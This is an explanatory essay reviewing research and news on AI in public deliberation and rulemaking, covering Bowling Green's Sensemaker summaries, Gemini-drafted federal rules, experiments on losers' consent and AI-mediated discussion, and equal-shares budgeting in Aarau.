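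Tessler and colleagues use a trilemma from the political scientist James Fishkin to explain why no format has solved this. A procedure can aim to include many people, give each an equal voice and have them think carefully, but it usually achieves one of these at the expense of another. Bowling Green's website included many people, while Taiwan's assembly gave a few hundred people time to think and an equal chance to speak.

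### What summaries can leave out

Moderators in Bowling Green removed some of the public's input before any AI system summarized it. *BG 2050* (Horowitz, 2025) reported that by early March, residents had submitted about 5,500 statements and moderators had kept nearly 3,500. They removed statements mainly for redundancy, which is sensible because residents don't want to vote on the same request many times. But if one resident writes "build more flats" and another writes "build more flats, but not on farmland", a moderator in a hurry might treat the second as a duplicate. The county would then lose the condition about farmland, which is the part that people disagree about.

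The AI summary can also leave out how much support an idea had. One of its highlights is "Statements also called for new museums and cultural centers". From this alone, a planner can't tell whether most voters wanted a museum or three people suggested one. Sensemaker measured agreement on the ideas, so the planner could look this up, but a summary should make that unnecessary.

AI doesn't always underrepresent minorities. The Habermas Machine's revised statements gave them slightly more of the wording than their share of the group. However, the people whose views it summarized could criticize its drafts and vote on them, whereas in Bowling Green the voting closed before Sensemaker wrote its report. Google's published figures for the project don't measure accuracy either. Google Cloud's *Warren County, KY is shaping its 25 year plan with Google AI* reports that the average saving was 28 days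 of work and that 83% of residents surveyed expected the AI report to lead to a better plan.

Unlike written comments, each Polis statement has its own votes, so anyone with the data can look for well-supported statements that the summary omits. Because a search for consensus alone would miss statements that one group strongly supported and the others opposed, a useful check would be to list those statements and count how many appear in the summary.

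### Federal rules drafted by Gemini

Gemini can also write policy without reading public input first. In January 2026 ProPublica reported, from internal records and interviews with six employees, that the US Department of Transportation planned to use Gemini to draft regulations. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff members that Gemini could do 80 to 90% of the work. According to notes of a meeting, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said, "We want good enough." He said that getting a draft shouldn't take more than 20 minutes and a rule should be ready for White House review in 30 days.

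In the demonstration, Gemini produced a document that looked like a proposed rule, but one employee recalled that it lacked the text that would go into the Code of Federal Regulations, the part that people have to obey. Another employee said the department had already used AI to draft an unpublished aviation rule. The department didn't respond to ProPublica's request for comment, and two senior federal technology officials doubted its claim to be leading a wider effort.

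Critics mostly worry about safety. The department's rules keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding. Mike Horton, its former acting AI chief, compared the plan to having a high school intern write the rules. *Trump’s AI-ification of the Rulemaking Process*, written by Skerry for the advocacy group Public Citizen, raises similar concerns. Staff could catch mistakes, but the department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers. Bridget Dooling, a professor of administrative law, thought it made sense to try such tools, but with a lot of scepticism.

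A better model would make fewer mistakes but wouldn't resolve the legal objection. Ascher (2026), in *Trump Administration Official Says Quiet Part Out Loud on AI-in-Government Plans*, explains that an agency must normally publish a proposed rule, consider and respond to public comments, and justify the final version. Courts can strike down a rule whose reasoning is arbitrary. Ascher argues that officials who merely proofread a model's output may not meet these duties, though no court has tested the argument.

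The public can therefore still comment on a rule that Gemini drafts. But agencies also use AI to read the comments. According to SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which quotes a Bloomberg report, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative tool to judge whether each comment supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI to categorize comments and detect their sentiment.

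This treats comments rather like votes on Polis, but an agency has to answer arguments no matter how few people make them. Suppose an engineer writes that she supports a new brake standard but that its test won't detect a common fault. A program could correctly file her comment under "support", and nobody might read the part about the test. If a model also drafted the rule, an objection could go through the whole process without any official considering it. In *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*, Newhouse (2026) reports mounting concern that AI could make agencies' decisions harder to explain and defend.

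Supporters expect AI to make public participation easier and to improve agencies' technical work, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law. The same family of models summarized Bowling Green's ideas and produced the department's demonstration draft. One could test what public input adds by having a model draft the same rule twice, with and without that input, and asking the people the rule affects to compare the drafts.

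### Twenty years for a kidney rule

The American rules for allocating donated kidneys developed slowly. In the early 2000s, Tessler and colleagues explain, allocation depended on how long patients had waited and how many years of life they could expect to gain. People objected that this might discriminate against older patients, overlook medical urgency and treat some demographic groups unfairly. Experts, patients and advocates debated the trade-offs over many rounds of consultation, which led to an algorithm that weighs ten variables.

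Doctors and patient groups widely praised it. David Robinson, who studied the process, credits it with better health for more people and a fairer allocation of organs. Patients could respond to a proposal, see what changed and respond again, which Boston's parents could not do before the district announced their children's start times. But the process took 20 years, according to Tessler and colleagues. During that time, people who needed a kidney lived, and in some cases died, under rules that many already considered unfair.

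Tessler and colleagues hope that AI can make consultation faster. Bowling Green's experience suggests that better summaries can save only so much time. Sensemaker processed the residents' ideas in minutes, but the county's plan came out more than 13 months after the voting closed. People spent most of that time meeting, arguing and merging their recommendations, which is also the part of the kidney process that its admirers praise.

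### Who has to reply

Officials in Taiwan and Kentucky were free to ignore the public's input, which fits Revel and Pénigaud's view that such results shouldn't be binding. The tenth of a city's residents who choose to take part have no obvious right to bind everyone else. Assembly members who change their minds in an afternoon might also change them again later.

But officials who are free to reject an idea can still be required to explain why. Federal agencies have a similar duty to people who comment on their rules, even when a model writes the first draft. Bowling Green's residents cast a million votes but got no right to an explanation. The county could give them that right by publishing every idea that won more than, say, 80% support, with a sentence on what it intends to do about each.

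## Whether people who lose accept the outcome

Most of the people researchers have asked about shared outputs had little to lose. The Pittsburgh participants called their system fair before anyone had lost a donation because of it, and the people who preferred the Habermas Machine's statements weren't bound by them. The Boston parents who protested did have something to lose, but nobody tested whether a different process would have made them more willing to accept the timetable.

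### An experiment in which everyone loses

Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, studied losers' consent by making every participant lose. They recruited 181 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and aimed for a balance of liberals, moderates and conservatives. Participants voted on three proposals: a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour, the use of race and gender in hiring to combat inequality, and a strong preference for domestic over foreign job applicants. After each vote, participants saw a page saying that the majority had decided against their position.

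About half the participants had done a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI about a week earlier. The AI asked about their lives, their views on the three topics and any experiences behind those views.

About half also saw a display after voting and before learning the result. A language model read each interview and predicted how strongly that person would support each proposal, putting people on the correct side 82% of the time. The display used these predictions to arrange the interviewees along a line from opposition to support. Participants had to open the profiles of an opponent, a supporter and someone in between. They could read about each person's life, listen to recordings of relevant experiences, such as a nurse's account of staff shortages, and guess how the person would vote.

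People therefore had both the interview and the display, only the interview, only the display, or neither, with 42 to 48 people in each group. The table shows how much higher the first three groups' answers were than those of the group that had neither, in standard deviations, a measure of how much people's answers vary. A rise of 0.71 would take someone from the middle of the group that had neither to about its top quarter.

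| | Display only | Interview only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding of the decisions | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.64 |
| Trust in the process | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.37 |
| Willingness to comply | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| Feeling heard | 0.29 | 0.51 | 0.60 |

On its own, the display had large effects on understanding and trust, both very unlikely to be due to chance (p < .001). The evidence for an effect on compliance is weaker, because a difference of 0.34 or more would occur about 6% of the time even if the display did nothing.

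After seeing the display, participants said their views had shifted a little, but their support for the proposals was about the same as before. They came to see the people who disagreed with them as more rational and more worthy of respect, by 0.58 in each case. This is roughly what losers' consent requires, since a loser has to accept the decision while still thinking it wrong. However, they became no more curious about the other participants and no more willing to talk to them. One person feared that a conversation with the other side wouldn't end well.

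### Why speaking up didn't build trust

Being interviewed for 45 minutes about their lives made people feel heard, but it didn't reliably raise their trust, and it seems to have weakened the effect of the display. The display raised trust by 0.71 among people who hadn't done the interview, but by only about 0.18 among those who had.

Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewees felt more invested in the process and so took defeat harder. One said that when a vote went her way "they must have listened", but that she wouldn't feel heard if it failed. If this is right, a city that invites residents to tell their stories and then decides against them could leave them angrier than if it had only held a vote.

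The difference in the display's effect on trust may instead reflect who took part. The interviewees had come back after a week, while the researchers recruited everyone else afresh for the vote. People who return for a second session may differ from those who sign up for one, and the researchers adjusted for age, income, politics and other characteristics but couldn't adjust for everything. The difference is also only moderately significant (p = .04), in a study that tested about twenty outcomes. It should be tested again before anyone plans a consultation around it.

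### What the display was up against

The people who saw no display learned only that a majority had decided against them, with a brief justification. One participant complained that "because the majority of people supported this" wasn't a reason. Almost any further information might have helped. A plain bar chart of the votes might explain much of the display's effect, since one person who saw the display particularly liked seeing how others had voted. People who listened to more of the recordings felt more connected to the speakers, but on most measures they answered much like everyone else. The experiment can't separate the effect of the voices from that of the chart.

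The setting was also artificial in ways that probably made losing easier to accept. The participants were earning $10 an hour, and the decisions were simulated, so nobody's wages or job prospects changed. Participants couldn't question the people whose stories they heard or propose a smaller rise in the minimum wage, though several wanted to. Because everyone lost, the results can't show whether the display narrows the gap in trust between losers and winners. Winners might also have trusted the process more after seeing it.

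### What the answers measure

Researchers use several kinds of question to find out whether people accept a decision, and a high score on one doesn't guarantee a high score on another.

| Measure | Typical statement | What agreement leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | The process was fair | Whether the person would follow the decision |
| Trust | I trust the legitimacy of the votes | Whether the votes deserve it |
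| Compliance | I would still adhere to the decision | Whether she would do so at a cost to herself |
| Satisfaction | I am satisfied with the decision | Whether she would accept losing |
| Feeling heard | I felt heard during this process | Whether anyone used what she said |

Compliance comes closest to losers' consent. Fulay and colleagues measured it with five statements, and the most direct one was about whether people would still adhere to decisions they disagreed with. The display's effect on that statement was only 0.14 points, on a survey that mostly used seven-point scales, and could easily be due to chance. Agreement with a more general statement about willingness to abide by the decisions rose by 0.88 points. So the display made people more trusting, but there is little evidence that it would make them obey a rule they opposed.

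The experiment's measure of understanding calls for even more caution, because the researchers had fixed every outcome in advance. People who had seen the display agreed more strongly that they understood how the decisions were made, but they were mistaken.

Asking people to pay is a stricter test than asking whether they would comply. *Legitimacy in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Engel, 2026) describes a laboratory experiment in which students did tedious work for money and owed 30% of their earnings in tax. The tax would go to organizations on a list of ten, and students could give up some of their earnings for a say in which ones received it. The more influence students had, the more honestly they paid their tax.

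The students' honesty is weaker evidence that people obey rules they have helped to make than it looks, because most of the students correctly expected others to choose organizations that they also found acceptable. Engel concludes that they wanted influence mainly to send the money where they wanted. Their honesty therefore doesn't show what people would do after having a say and losing, which is the situation Fulay and colleagues created.

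### Who stays away when AI runs the discussion

Some people may refuse to take part in making a decision, before there is any outcome to accept or reject. *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,850 people chosen to match the German adult population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as summarizing contributions or choosing participants. The descriptions said that AI tools would do three of the tasks and human moderators would do the other three. After each description, respondents rated how interested they would be in taking part and how good they expected the discussion to be.

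AI lowered interest by 0.30 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) and expected quality by 0.29 points (about 0.22 standard deviations), both on scales from 1 to 7. The researchers call these drops an "AI penalty". In standard deviations, they are much smaller than the display's effects on trust and understanding.

The penalty varied greatly with people's views of AI. It was bigger for those who saw AI as risky, and smaller or absent for those who saw benefits in it or thought it could have human qualities such as a sense of humour. The drop in interest grew by 0.13 points for each point by which someone's concern about AI's risks exceeded the average. For an otherwise typical person, the drop is therefore 0.56 points (0.30 + 2 × 0.13) if they are two points more worried than average, and only 0.04 if they are two points less worried. General attitudes to technology made no difference.

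Respondents particularly disliked using AI to summarize contributions, highlight and organize arguments, and combine opinions, which is what Sensemaker and the Habermas Machine do. They minded AI fact-checking much less, rating it about as highly as fact-checking by people. This fits the fairly warm reception of Community Notes.

These results seem to conflict with the Habermas Machine study, in which people preferred the AI's statements to those of amateur mediators. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch point out that their respondents only read about AI, whereas Tessler and colleagues' participants used it, and that using it may make people more favorable to it. That is plausible, but people have to decide whether to join before they have used the system. Tessler and colleagues' participants had also already agreed to take part in the research. The German survey dates from February 2025, and the penalty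 may have grown or shrunk as more people have started using AI.

If people who distrust AI stay away, they will have fewer votes in the discussion, be more likely to lose, and have an obvious reason to reject the result. Fulay and colleagues can't tell us how such people would respond to the display, because the voices in it came from people who had agreed to talk to an AI and share the recordings. A city could reduce the problem by letting residents contribute through a human interviewer, though AI would presumably still process what they said.

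### Decisions that officials make with AI's help

The German survey was about discussions, while Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) studied decisions. In *With AI through the energy crisis?*, they asked 1,205 people in Germany to judge how a region had chosen sites for wind turbines. In one version, an AI system proposed sites using geographical data, local population figures and evidence of how well residents would accept turbines. In the other, a council of citizens proposed them. A regional authority made the final decision in both.

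Some respondents also read a quotation from a minister presenting energy as a matter of national security. The quotation made no significant difference. The table gives average ratings for those who didn't read it.

| Rated from 1 to 5 | AI proposes sites | Citizens' council proposes sites |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens' influence on the process | 2.76 | 2.98 |
| Fairness and appropriateness of the process | 3.09 | 3.08 |
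| Chance of achieving its goals | 3.42 | 3.40 |
| Acceptance of the decision and satisfaction with it | 3.30 | 3.33 |

Only the difference in citizens' influence was statistically significant. This difference was surprisingly small, given that one version had a citizens' council and the other included citizens only in a dataset. Most planning decisions involve no citizens' council, so Lünich and colleagues think the AI version might have compared better with ordinary practice.

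As in the survey on deliberation, people's answers varied with their views of AI. Those who trusted AI more gave higher ratings for fairness and acceptance, and this association was stronger when AI had proposed the sites than when the council had.

These respondents had not lost anything, though, because they had no reason to think that a turbine would go up near their homes. Lünich and colleagues cite earlier research in which about half of Germans accepted onshore wind farms in general, but only 35% accepted one within 500 metres of where they lived. The survey also predates ChatGPT by a few months, as it ran in July and August 2022.

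The experiment did not test AI deciding alone, but Lünich and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which people preferred a combination of people and AI to AI alone. Newer surveys have found similar preferences. *Democracy by algorithm?*, which compared public attitudes in the United Kingdom and Japan, found more support for AI that assists elected representatives than for handing decisions over to it. Resistance to handing decisions over was especially strong in Britain. The Collective Intelligence Project, which worked with Anthropic on its public constitution, found that people want AI to explain, translate and summarize, but not to represent them in deliberation, and that they want to make the final decision themselves.

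That last finding is awkward for platforms such as Habermolt, where AI agents deliberate for their users. People may also treat such agents worse than they treat each other. *The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports an experiment with 2,234 participants in which groups of three bargained over how to share points. Each player was labelled as human or AI, although people made every decision. The instructions described the AI players as acting either independently or on behalf of a person.

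In mixed groups, players labeled as AI received lower opening offers, took part in fewer final agreements and earned about 18% less per round. They did worse even when all three players reached an agreement. Someone who sends an AI agent to negotiate could therefore lose because of the label, even if the agent represents her well, and it would be hard to persuade her that she had lost fairly.

### A budget rule that leaves fewer losers

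Another way to get people to accept an outcome is to reduce the number who lose. In June 2023, 1,703 people voted on how the Swiss city of Aarau should spend a public budget of 50,000 francs. Each voter distributed ten points among at least three of 33 projects.

Cities usually fund the most popular project, then the next most popular one they can still afford, and so on until the money runs out. Aarau instead used the method of equal shares, which gives every voter control of an equal part of the budget. A project wins if its supporters can pay for it together with what is left of their shares.

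Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues (2025), in *Upgrading Democracies with Fairer Voting Methods*, compared the usual rule with equal shares on Aarau's votes. The usual rule would have funded 7 projects, while equal shares funded 17. Five districts got more projects than they would have under the usual rule, and none got fewer.

The main loser was a project called "Wild bees' paradise". About 34% of voters supported it, making it the third most popular of the 33 projects, but it would have cost 40% of the budget. It would have won under the usual rule. Under equal shares, its supporters controlled only about 34% of the money, and they also had other projects to pay for.

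The researchers surveyed residents before and after the vote. The share who preferred equal shares to the usual rule rose from 54% to 80%, and the share who thought it fairer rose from 45% to 89%. A detailed explanation of the method added only about five percentage points. Seeing the winning projects was enough for most people. *Designing Digital Voting Systems for Citizens* (2023) describes a similar comparison in which participants saw the two rules' results labelled "Method A" and "Method B". They also judged the results of equal shares fairer, so the appealing name can't be the whole explanation.

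The size of the shift in Aarau is less certain. Residents judged the rules on a simple invented example before the vote and on the real result afterwards, so the questions in the two surveys weren't quite the same. The researchers could match only a few hundred people across the two, and they had helped the city design the process they were evaluating.

Pournaras and colleagues report that even supporters of the bee project preferred equal shares and found it fairer. This is the best evidence in the study that people who lose accept the outcome. But some people turned against equal shares, and they tended to have backed the bee project and to have seen few of their choices win. The researchers attribute this to self-interest and mistrust, while crediting those who moved towards equal shares with democratic values such as altruism. This seems unfair, because a person whose project came third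 out of 33 and still lost has good reason to question the rule.

Many other residents had the same doubt. Although 89% considered equal shares fairer overall, only 41% said it was fair that popular projects don't easily get funding under the rule. People can approve of a rule because of the 17 projects it funds and still object to how it treats a project it doesn't fund.

Which voting rule people find legitimate may also depend on how divided they are. Hausladen, Hänggli Fricker and Helbing (2024), in *How voting rules impact legitimacy*, had 120 people vote by four methods. In a highly polarized situation, participants saw majority voting as less legitimate than methods that let them express their preferences in more detail, such as a form of Borda count.

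Equal shares couldn't have helped Boston, because each school can open at only one time. When only one option can win, some people will lose completely under any rule, and the city has to hope they accept the process.

### Gaining acceptance for a bad decision

To make sure that every participant lost, Fulay and colleagues also selected the crowd in the display from the real interviews according to how the participant had voted. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd with an average predicted support of 41%, while opponents saw one with an average of 63%, so each participant appeared to be in the minority.

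The researchers needed to do this to study losing, but the experiment also showed, unintentionally, that a display can lead people to trust a process that doesn't deserve it. Among people who hadn't done the interview, those who saw the display agreed more strongly that they trusted the legitimacy of the votes, by about 1.5 points, the largest rise on any of the statements about trust.

A few participants were suspicious. One who saw no display called the process "rigged". Another who saw the display wondered whether the percentages were real, but felt reassured after finding a recording of their own voice among the profiles. The recordings were genuine, but the choice of whose to include was misleading, and nobody could have detected that by listening to them.

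A council could do the same thing without lying. It could start its display with moving, sincere accounts from people who benefit from its plan and leave residents to look for accounts from people the plan harms. Few would look, judging by the experiment, where participants could open as many profiles as they liked but opened about four on average, including three that were compulsory. Boston's officials might have calmed some of the protest with recordings of exhausted teenagers, without changing any start times.

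There is still good reason to show people who lose what others have experienced. A parent who learns why others wanted the change has a better basis for judging it, and even a good decision needs people's cooperation. But a rise in trust is good only if the process is trustworthy. Researchers could test for this by showing the same display after an honest count and after a rigged one, and giving participants a way to tell the two apart, such as the full list of votes. A well-designed display would raise trust in the honest count and lower it in the rigged one.

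The participants' suggestions would help with this. They asked to see who had voted and how, to have someone trustworthy vouch for the process, and to be able to vote again or revise a proposal. An independent body could choose the featured profiles and publish how it chose them. These measures would make a sound decision easier to defend, and would give people on the losing side the evidence they need to challenge an unsound one.
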